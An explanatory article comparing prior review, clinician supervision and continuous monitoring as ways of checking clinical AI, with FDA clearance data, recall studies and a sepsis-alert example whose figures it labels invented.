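# Prior review, clinician supervision and continuous monitoring of clinical AI

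## What are the three ways of checking a clinical AI system?

Clinical AI is software built on machine learning, including generative models, whose output bears on a patient's diagnosis, treatment or triage. The term excludes billing and scheduling programs unless they affect care. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a scoping review of work on the oversight of such systems, draws roughly the same line. People can check this software before it affects any patient, each time it produces an output, or by measuring its performance over months and years of use. The dispute is about whether approval in advance is still necessary if a clinician reviews every output and the hospital monitors the system's performance. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices, also raised this question in August 2026, when it invited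 views on whether more uncertainty before approval of generative AI devices could be acceptable if robust monitoring followed.

### Risk scores, image readers and generative assistants

A risk score uses data from a patient's record to estimate the chance of some event. A hospital might use one to warn staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An image reader marks what looks abnormal in a scan, such as a suspicious nodule in a thyroid ultrasound. A generative assistant writes text, such as a draft reply to a patient's message, which a doctor then edits and sends.

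*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) points out that radiology software is regulated as a medical device, while hospitals often develop their own emergency-department risk scores and family doctors often use general-purpose generative tools, both without regulation. A good part of clinical AI is therefore already used without a regulator's approval, so nobody has to argue for giving that approval up.

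The categories also overlap. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two products, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, that read a chest X-ray and then draft a preliminary report for a radiologist to review. (Both received the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation in 2026, which helps a product through development and review but is not approval.) The form of the output matters more than the category to anyone checking the software. A hospital can compare a risk estimate with what later happened to the patient, but it has no single right answer to compare with a paragraph of prose. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, also note that generative output can vary with the prompt and the context.

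### What each check examines

Prior review is any check a system must pass before it affects patients; critics and defenders also call it a gate or a preventive barrier. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, separates central review, by the FDA or a national accreditation laboratory, from local review by the hospital about to use the product in its own environment. An ethics committee (in the US, an institutional review board), which approves research on people, may also have to agree. The hospital can also run a silent trial, in which the system works on live patient data but the staff giving care never see its output. The reviewer assesses the system as a whole, once or once per version, and can refuse it, which is the only available remedy that acts before any patient is exposed to a fault.

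In clinician supervision, a clinician reviews each output before it takes effect. The main advantage is that the clinician presumably knows things about the patient that the software does not. Toro-Tobon describes a case that shows the burden this can place on the clinician. An endocrinologist scans a patient's thyroid and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, but the AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. If the endocrinologist accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If the endocrinologist overrides it, they have to document their reasons, reassure the patient and carry the liability if the tool turns out to be right. Either decision affects only this nodule. The tool will assess the next patient's scan the same way unless someone reports the problem and someone else acts on the report.

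Monitoring is repeated measurement of a deployed system's inputs, outputs, use and results, with rules for responding to a change. A hospital team or the manufacturer tracks the system's record over many patients. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) lists adjusting the model, narrowing its scope, suspending it and decommissioning it as possible responses. A hospital can also write a stop rule, a condition fixed in advance under which staff restrict the system or switch it off. These responses come after some patients have received faulty outputs, since those outputs are the evidence.

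| | Prior review | Clinician supervision | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people check | The system, once or once per version | One output for one patient | The system's record over time |
| Who checks | Regulator, ethics committee, hospital | The clinician giving care | Hospital team or manufacturer |
| When | Before the system affects patients | Before each output takes effect | Throughout use |
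| Remedy for a fault | Refuse the system, or demand changes | Reject or correct that output | Adjust, restrict or switch off the system |

### An invented sepsis alert

An invented hospital makes the differences easier to see, and all its figures are made up. It admits 1,000 patients a week, of whom 50 have sepsis. A risk score runs on every admission and sends an alert when the estimated risk passes a threshold. In an ordinary week the results look like this:

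| Invented weekly figures | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the system does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. A doctor looking at an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. About seven in ten alerts are false because 10% of the 950 patients without sepsis is more people than 80% of the 50 with it. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition, here 855 of 865, or nearly 99%.

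Predictive value depends on how common the condition is. Suppose that in a quiet week only 25 of the 1,000 patients have sepsis, while the model, its sensitivity and its specificity are unchanged. The software now sends 20 true alerts and about 98 false ones, so the share of correct alerts drops from 30% to 17%.

The risk score behind the alert is well calibrated if, among the patients it gives a 30% risk, about 30 in every 100 turn out to have sepsis. A score can rank patients correctly and still be poorly calibrated. If it doubled every estimate, the ranking would stay the same, but far more patients would pass a fixed threshold and staff would get more alerts than they could handle.

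Calculating any of these numbers requires knowing which 50 patients had sepsis. That knowledge is the label, meaning the confirmed outcome, such as a verified diagnosis, that people judge an output against. The label arrives after the alert, sometimes long after, and it can be wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which generative models extracted hospital quality measures from patient records. Where the models and the human abstractors disagreed, the humans were wrong in nearly half the cases. A hospital that assumed its abstractors were always right would have counted those human errors as software errors.

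Drift is a change over time in the patients, the data or the link between data and outcome that can alter a system's performance. The quiet week is a mild example of a change in the patients. A new laboratory machine that reports results on a different scale would be a change in the data. Measured performance can also fall without any such change, because staff act on the alerts. Poursoltan and colleagues explain that if treatment prevents the bad outcome in patients whom the model flagged, the link between prediction and outcome weakens even though the patients are better off. If early antibiotics in the invented hospital stop the infection in 10 of the 40 correctly flagged patients before a chart reviewer would label it sepsis, the records then hold 40 cases of sepsis, 30 of them flagged. Measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 75%, and the share of alerts that are correct falls from 30%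 to 22%.

### Why a clinician cannot see a rate

The invented figures suggest that a hospital can have supervision without monitoring, or the reverse, though much of the debate treats both as "human oversight". If 50 doctors share the 1,000 admissions equally, each has 20. In a typical week, each doctor has one patient with sepsis and sees two or three alerts, most of them false. The software misses 10 cases across the hospital, so each doctor encounters a missed case about once every five weeks.

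If sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, the hospital misses 20 cases a week instead of 10, which is a serious failure. But each doctor misses only one case every two and a half weeks instead of every five, and could not tell that from bad luck without keeping a tally for months, which doctors on a ward do not do. A missed case also produces no alert, so even a doctor who conscientiously reviews every output has nothing to review. The lack of an alert may also reassure the doctor, since people tend to accept a machine's output, or its failure to give an alert, over other evidence (automation bias).

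Monitoring has the opposite limitation. Once the labels are available, a team that reviews the results for all 1,000 admissions can see that misses have doubled, but it cannot tell which of tonight's patients the software has just missed. Because the two checks find different faults, doing more of one does not make up for lacking the other.

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) is a professional body for people who work on health information systems. Its *Proposed Policy Positions* describe "human in the loop" as "widely endorsed but poorly defined" and divide it into four loops. In the design loop, clinicians and patients help to shape the tool. The governance loop, which is prior review, settles who approves the tool and on what evidence. In the clinical loop, the clinician decides whether to accept, modify or override an output. The learning loop is monitoring and updating.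 These distinctions are useful, but keeping the old name for all four loops is less useful, because a hospital can then truthfully claim a human in the loop whether a nurse reads every alert or a committee only approved the tool once. AMIA thinks the clinical loop is insufficient because a clinician has limited information in any one interaction, which is close to the arithmetic above.

The European Union's AI law also requires broader supervision than bedside review. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide named after that law, tells healthcare facilities to designate qualified people to supervise each high-risk system and to give them the authority and technical means to adapt or deactivate it. Bedside review is not enough for this because a ward doctor who can dismiss an alert usually cannot turn the system off for the whole hospital.

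### In, on and out of the loop

A separate set of terms describes how much the software does before a person checks it. In AMIA's one-page diagram *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, a human in the loop reviews and approves before any action. With a human on the loop, the AI acts independently while a person supervises and intervenes if needed. With the human out of the loop, the AI decides and acts without human review.

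At the invented hospital, a doctor in the loop reads the sepsis alert and decides whether to order blood tests and antibiotics. With staff on the loop, the alert automatically orders the blood tests, and a nurse audits some of the orders the next morning. With staff out of the loop, the alert still orders the tests, but nobody examines individual orders. These distinctions do not apply during a silent trial, because nobody who could act on the output sees it.

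"On the loop" can mean live or delayed supervision, and the difference matters in medicine. AMIA's wording would fit a person who watches live and can step in. Poursoltan and colleagues define the arrangement as asynchronous, meaning that the system acts and staff review flagged or sampled cases afterwards. They therefore ask whether reviewers find errors "while corrective action remains possible". An unneeded blood test is a small harm that a nurse can discover the next day, but by then an unneeded drug would already be in the patient's body. They also describe an "automated" arrangement in which the software still passes certain cases to staff under criteria that the hospital set beforehand, so it may leave staff plenty of work. For many uses, they write, a human in the loop may remain the right long-term choice rather than a step towards automation.

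In sampled review, the system acts without case-by-case approval and people audit a share of its outputs. It is the form of on-the-loop oversight closest to monitoring. The nurse who audits a tenth of the invented hospital's alerts reads 13 or 14 a week, and over a couple of months can estimate what share of them are right. The nurse cannot estimate from alerts alone how many cases the software misses. That also requires auditing charts where the software raised no alert. A tenth of those is about 86 charts a week, which would include one missed case on average.

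The sources differ on how these arrangements should relate to prior review. AMIA holds that a tool's risk depends on the degree of human supervision. It wants the heaviest regulatory scrutiny for fully autonomous systems and reports that people generally see clinician-mediated tools as lower risk. On that reasoning, a system supervised by a clinician can have a lighter review, which makes it important that the clinician catches its errors. *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* (Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2025) instead proposes that a hospital first assess the risk, based on the system's technical robustness, the practical obstacles to using it, and its likely harms and benefits. A minimal-risk system may then be used with surveillance of its outputs and little human oversight. A riskier one needs stricter human oversight as well as research ethics approval and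 rigorous clinical evidence, so a clinician's supervision does not replace prior review.

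## What does review before deployment test, and what does it miss?

Clinical AI can face five forms of review before deployment, though very few systems go through all five. A regulator may have to clear it for sale, and an ethics committee may have to approve its use. The hospital can test it on its own past records (local validation), run it on live data without showing clinicians the output (a silent trial), or compare outcomes for patients randomly assigned to care with or without it (a randomised trial).

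### Regulatory clearance

To sell the invented sepsis alert to US hospitals, a company would most likely send the FDA a premarket notification called a 510(k). (Some software that only advises clinicians needs no clearance because it falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, as Mondaq's *FDA Loosens The Reins* explains.) The company has to show that the alert is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* defines this as being as safe and effective as the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions.

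The company submits safety and performance data, and clinical data only where appropriate. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* reports that the average submission is over 1,000 pages. If the reviewers do not find the new device equivalent to the older one, the company may not sell it by this route. Because the reviewers are comparing the two devices, they can clear the alert if it performs as well as an older alert, even if no one has shown that the older alert helps patients.

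Two other routes have stricter requirements. De Novo classification is for devices of low to moderate risk that have no predicate. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices, and the company must show that the device is safe and effective independently of any other product. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* gives median review times of 134 days for a 510(k), 264 for De Novo and 349 for premarket approval.

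Almost all AI devices take the 510(k) route. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, of which 1,553 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances, 40 were De Novo grants and 21 were premarket approvals. A De Novo device can serve as a predicate for later devices. Twenty-two of the 40 grants created product categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 more devices. Alshahrani also cites earlier work that traced the predicates of many AI devices back to products without AI. The FDA can bar a device from use as a predicate, and says it has done so for 1,758 devices since 1976, most of them since 2012.

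Companies' testing is fairly limited, at least in radiology. According to *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, 33 of 717 devices (5%) were tested prospectively, meaning on new cases as they arrived rather than on stored ones. Only 56 (8%) were tested with a human in the loop. These counts come from summary documents, so a company may have done tests that its summary leaves out. Still, a regulator who has seen only the software's accuracy on stored cases knows little about what doctors will do with its output.

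### Recalls of cleared devices

If a lack of clinical validation matters, devices without it should be recalled more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* by matching 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They grouped the devices by whether the FDA's summaries reported no validation, validation on a past dataset, or a prospective trial.

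Sixty devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recall events. Of those events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate earlier researchers had reported for 510(k) devices in general. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events. After adjustment for manufacturer type, clearance year and specialty, devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

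That is a warning, but it doesn't show that a clinical study would have prevented the recalls. The same analysis gave an odds ratio of 5.9 for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch early. Alternatively, these companies may have more customers, who find more faults. A recall requires somebody to notice the problem, so a bad device that nobody monitors may never be recalled. The study also leaves out software updates that companies did not label as recalls.

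A later analysis found a weaker link between clinical studies and recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices to August 2024, by which time companies had recalled 43. Before adjustment, the recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. After adjustment, the gap shrank. For a typical radiology product that combines software with hardware, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely. Hardware seemed to matter more than clinical evidence, as companies had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of the standalone software.

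The adjustment may go too far, though, because Ren and colleagues also controlled for problems that users and manufacturers had reported after launch. If weak evidence leads to recalls by letting faulty products through, those reports are a step between the two, and controlling for them hides some of the effect. "Clinical study" is also a loose category. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found details of the study design for only 4 of the 13 recalled devices that had reported a clinical study.

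The FDA defends the 510(k) route on the grounds that fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices a year are subject to a recall in its two more serious classes. In April 2026 the agency rejected a petition to let companies that already held a clearance release certain new image-reading products without another one. Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, supported the petition, and its *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* lists post-market monitoring, transparency and training among the safeguards that would apply instead of a new clearance. RSNA, a society of radiologists, objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small changes to old ones.

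Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the FDA refused because performance varies between devices, false results are a risk and monitoring after sale has limits. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes another reason from the decision letter, that a company with a clearance may not be proficient even in the processes behind its already cleared device. This is a judgement about risk, and the recall studies give it only modest support.

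### The *Bioethics* algorithm and Consent-GPT

Clearance lets a company sell the alert. An ethics committee decides whether a particular hospital may try it on particular patients. Hospitals need some way of deciding which systems to send to the committee, and Allen and colleagues proposed one in the journal *Bioethics*. Their "algorithm" is a procedure for people to follow, designed for black-box AI, meaning systems whose route from input to output nobody can follow. They argue that hospitals should judge such systems by the risk of using them, and point out that doctors prescribe paracetamol without understanding how it works.

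Their worked case is Consent-GPT, a proposed language model that would talk with patients in the weeks before surgery as part of obtaining informed consent. The clinicians and managers who want to introduce it go through these steps:

1. They assess technical robustness. They need a reasonable scientific case, which may rest on evidence from outside medicine, and they reject a system that has none. For Consent-GPT, Allen and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which language models gave clinical information of a quality comparable to that from physicians.
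2. They look for ways the system could fail in practice, such as biased training data, incompatible equipment or unclear legal responsibility, and check what the regulator requires. No tool like Consent-GPT had market approval when they wrote.
3. They estimate harms and benefits, weigh one against the other, and put the system in a risk category. Consent-GPT could misinform a patient, steer the decision or miss signs that the patient is under pressure. It could also give patients more time and better information. Allen and colleagues call it moderate risk.
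4. They apply the safeguards for that category.
5. They check that the system is worth its cost, and ask for patients' consent if patients will deal with it directly. A patient could refuse Consent-GPT and talk to a clinician.

| Category | Ethics committee approval | Human oversight | Evidence to collect | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk ("standard use") | No | Minimal, with monitoring and audits | Surveillance during use | Discharge summaries, diagnostic image analysis |
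| Moderate risk ("innovative use") | Yes | Human in the loop | Comparative study, such as a randomised trial | Consent-GPT, judging urgency in emergency departments |
| High risk ("experimental use") | Yes | Human in the loop | Early study of safety and usefulness in live care | Embryo selection |

Only the moderate category goes straight to a randomised trial because Allen and colleagues are following the phases of drug testing. Researchers first study a risky new drug on a small scale to see whether it is safe enough for a large trial.

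The arithmetic in step 3 gives a product a higher benefit score when the evidence that it works is weaker. Allen and colleagues define risk as the probability of a harm, times its severity, times the uncertainty of those estimates, where uncertainty is 1 divided by confidence. Doubt therefore raises the risk, which is sensibly cautious. But they calculate expected benefit in the same way, so a benefit with a probability of 0.3 and a size of 10 scores 3 with full confidence and 6 with a confidence of 0.5. They set no numerical thresholds and leave the weighing to discussion, so perhaps nobody would apply the formula literally, but a hospital that did would get bad answers.

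A bigger worry is that the people who want the system decide whether it is minimal risk, and if they decide it is, the committee never sees it. When it is unclear whether the benefits outweigh the risks, they are supposed to consult outside experts, but they may still go ahead if the experts disagree with each other.

The committee would see an application for Consent-GPT containing the technical case, the plan for dealing with failures and the risk evaluation. If the committee approved it, staff would at first evaluate every conversation and the surgeon would review each patient's consent. Later they might review only conversations that the software, a clinician or the patient had flagged as difficult. All three could fail to flag a fluent but false answer, so the length and findings of the full review matter a good deal.

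### Do ethics committees have the remit and the expertise?

Samuel and Derrick (2019) write in *Defining ethical standards for the application of digital tools* that a large proportion of UK health research using AI methods is exempt from committee scrutiny because it relies on anonymous health records or public social media data. Their source is Samuel's unpublished observations. The exemption made sense when the main danger of such research was a breach of privacy, but it makes less sense when the research produces a model that will later influence decisions about other people.

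Ethics committees also lack expertise in AI. Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2025), in *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics*, report that committee members in Europe and elsewhere doubt their own ability to assess AI projects and tend to overestimate or underestimate the ethical issues. Committees are used to reviewing consent and privacy, but they do not systematically examine bias, explainability or overreliance on the software, although these are the problems most likely to affect care.

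Aucouturier and Grinbaum's remedy is a three-hour course, which they have run in France and South Africa. Committee members get a checklist with eight chapters and a glossary of twelve terms, and practise on three mock projects. One is a breast cancer diagnosis system for a network of hospitals, where trainees should ask whether the training data represent the patients and whether doctors will lose their own skill. The feedback they describe is qualitative, so it cannot show whether trained committees catch more faults. Three hours also seems too short to prepare someone to challenge a company's validation study, though Aucouturier and Grinbaum do want committees to add AI ethics professionals and consult technical experts.

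Their deeper objection to one-off advance review is that many problems appear only during development and use. They want those specialists to follow a project throughout, and warn that committees would be overburdened without extra resources. This would keep advance approval and add continuing oversight.

Samuel and Derrick go further and argue for review after the fact, by which they mean after the research but before wide use. They compare the process to the approval of a new drug. Researchers would first deposit their algorithms and data in a national repository, where others could test them. A committee of scientists, ethicists, users and lay people would then check the validation and could ask for more. Samuel and Derrick cite Google Flu Trends as a warning, because it tried to predict influenza from internet searches and missed the peak of the 2013 US season. A committee reviewing the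 research plan could hardly have foreseen that failure, but one reviewing the finished model might have asked how well search terms track illness. Their proposal moves prior review to a better moment, and does not support using a system on patients first and checking it later.

### Local validation

Before using a system, a hospital can run it on its own past records and compare the outputs with what happened to the patients. This tests whether the performance the company reported holds for the hospital's patients and equipment. If it doesn't, the hospital can refuse to buy the system or ask for changes.

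The standard example is a 2018 study in which John Zech and colleagues trained a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two US hospital systems. About a third of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about one in a hundred from the other. A model could identify almost perfectly which system an image came from, and the system alone was a good predictor of the diagnosis. The pneumonia model ranked an X-ray with pneumonia above one without it 93.1% of the time on new images from the same two systems, but 81.5% of the time on images from a third.

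A reviewer who saw only the 93.1% would have had no reason to object. The test at a third site, which was also prior review, exposed the fault before any patient was affected. The case therefore supports testing the system again at each new site rather than relying on a single central approval. Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, add that much of the training data for medical AI comes from high-level hospitals, so community clinics may have more reason than most to run their own test, though they are probably also the least able to afford one.

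A model can look better when tested on old records than it would in live use, because staff may have added a laboratory result or a diagnosis hours after the software would have had to make its prediction. The test also will not show that the developer picked the wrong thing to predict, since a model can predict the wrong thing very accurately.

### Silent trials

A silent trial avoids the problem of testing on finished records because the sepsis alert runs on live data. Reviewers later work out which patients had sepsis and compare that with the stored alerts. Allen and colleagues place silent evaluation in the technical stage of their algorithm and liken it to testing a drug before giving it to patients.

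The length of the trial depends on the number of sepsis cases, because sensitivity is a share of those cases alone. With 50 a week, four weeks give 200. If the software flags 160 of them, the measured sensitivity is 80%, and its standard error is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 5.5 points either way, so the hospital can be fairly sure that the true sensitivity lies between 74.5% and 85.5%. A sample of this size is enough to reject a system whose true sensitivity is 60%, but not to distinguish 80% from 77%. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases, which would take sixteen weeks to collect.

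An average can also hide a failure in one group. If 40 of the 200 cases are in patients with kidney disease, the margin of error for them is about 12 percentage points, so the software could be clearly worse for these patients without the trial showing it. Rare faults are even harder to detect. In four weeks covering 4,000 admissions, a fault that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a one in three chance of appearing.

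Reviewers also have to check charts without an alert, as in the nurse's audit. Otherwise they will miss the same 40 cases the software missed, and the software's sensitivity will look perfect.

In a silent trial, nobody acts on the alerts, so the alerts cannot change the outcomes that reviewers use to judge them. This gives the hospital a clean baseline that monitoring cannot recover later. But the trial cannot show how staff would respond to the alerts, including whether doctors would ignore the 95 false alerts a week or stop looking for sepsis in patients without an alert.

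### Randomised trials

A randomised trial tests the software together with the staff who use it. The researchers submit a plan to an ethics committee, randomly assign patients to care with or without the alert, and compare the two groups' outcomes. If doctors ignore an accurate alert, the trial will show no benefit, and the hospital can decline to adopt it.

Very few AI devices have faced this test, or any other test of patient outcomes. The number is three, according to the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

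Part of the reason is the number of patients a trial needs. Suppose that 20% of the invented hospital's sepsis patients die, and that the alert would reduce this to 17%, an excellent result. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference needs about 2,600 sepsis patients in each group. At 50 cases a week, enrolling them would take two years, compared with four weeks for the silent trial. If doctors who see alerts for some patients also become more watchful with the rest, the difference between the groups will shrink, and the researchers may have to randomise whole wards or hospitals, which requires even more patients. Several hospitals together could finish sooner, but by the time one hospital finished alone, the company might well have replaced the version being tested.

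## Why might supervision and monitoring replace prior review, and why might they not?

People who want more monitoring and less prior review often point to trials that end after the version they test has been replaced. In its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asked about accepting more uncertainty in return for monitoring, but left open whether it would need new legal powers to do so. The paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

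One of the plainest cases for the trade comes from Innolitics, a firm that builds medical software and prepares FDA submissions. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a premarket study as a snapshot of one version in one test population. Monitoring continues after launch and can find failures that nobody predicted, so on this view the FDA would get more evidence while companies spent less. Innolitics has a commercial interest, since its clients would save money and it sells the testing systems that monitoring needs. (It also sells the design of premarket studies, so it would lose some work too.)

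Not all device makers want a new arrangement. AdvaMed, their lobby group, told the FDA that the existing rules were probably good enough for generative AI (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*).

### Systems that accept any question

The FDA says it is reconsidering prior review because a generative assistant accepts any text and may answer the same question differently on different days. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the agency: "It may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input."

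No test of any medical product covers every case, so testers take a sample and estimate how large the remaining risk could be. If they hold 3,000 conversations with an assistant and find no dangerous answer, a standard rule of thumb, 3 divided by the number of tests, gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an assistant that holds 10,000 conversations a week could still give ten dangerous answers a week, which is a good reason to keep monitoring it. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble the ones patients will have. For open-ended software, ensuring this is harder than running enough tests.

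A small test before use can still reveal a large fault. The Progressive's *The AI Race is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), an opinion article in favour of stronger federal rules, cites a study in which a language model underestimated the urgency of 52% of medical emergencies in a structured test. A hospital that relied on monitoring instead could have found this fault only after patients had delayed going to the emergency department.

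Developers can also reduce what needs testing. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc in which, according to Innolitics, a language model handles the conversation and passes information to a fixed protocol. Reviewers can check the protocol's rules in the usual way, but they still have to test whether the model passes it the right information.

The FDA still considers testing worthwhile despite the size of the problem. It proposes a benchmark with ten elements, such as recognising an emergency, staying within the product's intended scope and performing equally well for different groups of patients. Companies would then confirm the results on patient records, in a silent trial, with actors playing patients, through clinicians' review of real cases or in a prospective study. The FDA might let companies start selling with less of this evidence.

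### New sites and new versions

Central approval cannot guarantee that a model will perform well at every site, as the pneumonia model's worse results at a third hospital system show. The American College of Radiology (ACR), which represents radiologists, wants the FDA to consider requirements for validation at each site, comparisons between sites and stronger oversight after sale. It also recommends using existing quality programmes, including its own registries, so it has an institutional interest in what the FDA decides.

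But a hospital can learn most of this from local validation and a silent trial, before the system affects any patient, and needs live use only to find out how staff respond. 24x7 Magazine reports that the American Hospital Association (AHA) warns that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff and technical resources to manage complex AI systems. A policy that relied on local monitoring would be hardest for these hospitals to carry out, whereas central review at least gives them the benefit of somebody else's testing.

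A better argument for monitoring is that a device can change after launch. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the underlying model, the prompts, the guardrails and the user interface as parts that can change. Many companies also build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model owned by another company, which may alter it without telling them. Innolitics proposes a nightly test to detect such changes. One AI model would generate artificial cases suited to the hospital, software would work out the right answers, and comparing these with the device's outputs would reveal any change by morning.

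That would be useful, but a company can also test in advance any change it chooses to make. It can contractually require the supplier to keep the old version available, so that it can run the same test on the new version and switch only if the results are still acceptable. Monitoring is indispensable for changes that nobody chose, such as a different mix of patients, but artificial cases help there only if someone keeps them similar to the real ones. Monitoring also needs a baseline, which Innolitics itself says the premarket assessment would provide. A company that did less testing before launch would therefore have less to compare its later results with.

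### The cost of waiting

If the hypothetical sepsis alert would save lives, patients die while the hospital waits for it. More generally, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers, suppliers of foundation models and hospital systems, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could delay useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber accepts that rules can be too loose as well as too strict, and it wants the evidence required to scale with risk. Innolitics says that the cost of premarket evidence can bankrupt a company before it sells anything.

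Hospitals want useful products sooner but would have to do some of the monitoring. The AHA suggests that companies could submit detailed monitoring plans, with extra controls where appropriate, in exchange for a more streamlined clearance. It also asks that monitoring not be too burdensome and that it focus on higher-risk devices.

The argument from delay assumes that the product works, which is what the review is supposed to test. If doctors become less vigilant because an inaccurate alert has not gone off, waiting for a review saves lives. Review has also caused fairly little delay for most products so far, since a typical 510(k) review takes under five months and few radiology devices were tested prospectively. Requiring randomised trials of every product would cause much longer delays.

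Defenders of prior review often reply that some harm cannot be undone. Switching off an alert does not help a patient who has already died or had an unnecessary operation. But patients can also die because a good alert was not available, so irreversibility alone does not settle the question. The argument for prior review is strongest when existing care is good and the software would displace part of it. The case for accepting some uncertainty is much stronger when patients would otherwise get no care at all.

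Reversing the decision to start also takes more than switching the software off. After a year with the alert, the invented hospital may have cancelled its nurses' separate sepsis checks and hired doctors who have never worked there without it. If monitoring then shows that the alert is poor, the hospital has to rebuild the old routine before it can safely withdraw the software. That gives managers good reason to delay the decision by asking for more data.

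### Learning like a junior doctor

Medicine already lets people with limited experience treat patients. A junior doctor works under supervision, takes on more as they improve, and never has to prove in advance that they can handle every case. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the FDA's proposal as modelled on this system of training, licensing, supervised practice and periodic reassessment. Innolitics names several academic sources for the idea, including a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel.

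The comparison with junior doctors supports prior review at least as much as it supports supervised use. A junior doctor studies for years and passes examinations before taking responsibility for anyone's care. The FDA's version keeps that order, with the benchmark as the examination. Dropping the benchmark and keeping only the supervision would depart from how medical schools train doctors.

Passing an examination is also weaker evidence of ability in software than in a person. A student who can answer questions on kidney disease has probably learned much that the examiners did not ask about. Digital Health Insights notes that an early version of ChatGPT passed the US medical licensing examination in 2023, but hospitals did not take that as proof that it could care for patients. The Chamber of Commerce also objects to testing for general "competency" and wants companies to show that a product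 can do its particular tasks.

A mistake in software can also affect far more patients than a junior doctor's. A junior doctor with a mistaken belief about sepsis affects the patients on one ward until a senior colleague corrects it. Software with the same error may run in hundreds of hospitals, and a doctor who overrides it in one does not correct it in the others. Wide use does make the software's record easier to study, but this helps only if someone studies it. Comparing AI to a supervised junior doctor also assumes that supervisors catch mistakes, and the evidence on whether clinicians catch those made by AI is mixed at best.

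### Learning on patients who have not agreed

If a hospital learns whether the alert works by using it, the first patients are in effect test subjects. *High-reward, high-risk technologies* (Corfmat, Martineau and Régis, 2025) notes that many Western legal systems require free and informed consent to any medical examination or treatment. A patient with suspected sepsis may consent to antibiotics without being told that software prompted the prescription. According to MedTech Dive, the patient advocate Grace Cordovano complained to the FDA's advisers that patients have "no idea" where AI is involved in their care, and cited a survey in which about 91% wanted to be told.

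The rules are also stricter for a hospital that tests the alert than for one that simply adopts it. Giving the alert to a random half of patients and comparing the results counts as research and needs an ethics committee's approval, while switching it on for everyone may need no approval. The British paediatrician Richard Smithells made the same complaint about drugs in the 1970s. Replacing prior review with monitoring would widen this gap, because early patients would supply the evidence that trial participants now supply, but without a trial's protections.

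Some ethicists defend learning from patients without asking each one. In a 2013 framework for a "learning health care system", Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass and colleagues argued that the sharp distinction between research and treatment is a poor guide to who needs protection. They also argued that patients have some obligation to contribute to learning because they benefit from what doctors learned from earlier patients. In practice, requiring consent before including any record in the hospital's monitoring would leave out patients who refused or were too ill to answer, and the sickest patients matter most in sepsis.

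This is a good defence of monitoring, but a weaker one of using an untested system. Counting the sepsis cases that an alert missed adds little risk beyond some loss of privacy, whereas letting an alert of unknown accuracy influence treatment may add a great deal. One of the best reasons to run a silent trial is that the hospital can learn from patients' data without adding the risk to their treatment.

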